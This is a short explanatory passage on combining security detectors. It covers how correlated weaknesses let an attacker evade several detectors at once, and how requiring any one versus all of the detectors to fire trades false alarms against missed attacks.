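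If an attacker could evade each of three detectors half the time, and the detectors' weaknesses were unrelated, the attacker would evade all three only 1 time in 8. Detectors that read the same data may well share weaknesses. When Goyal and colleagues ran three of the provenance detectors they tested together, no single disguise evaded all three, but a combination of disguises did. A network sensor, an email filter and a decoy account record different data, so one disguise is less likely to work on them all.

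If any one of the detectors can raise an alarm, adding detectors also adds false alarms. On Axelsson's network, using three detectors instead of one, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, could lower precision from about two-thirds to 40%. Requiring all three to agree would avoid this, but then an attacker would have to fool only one of them.
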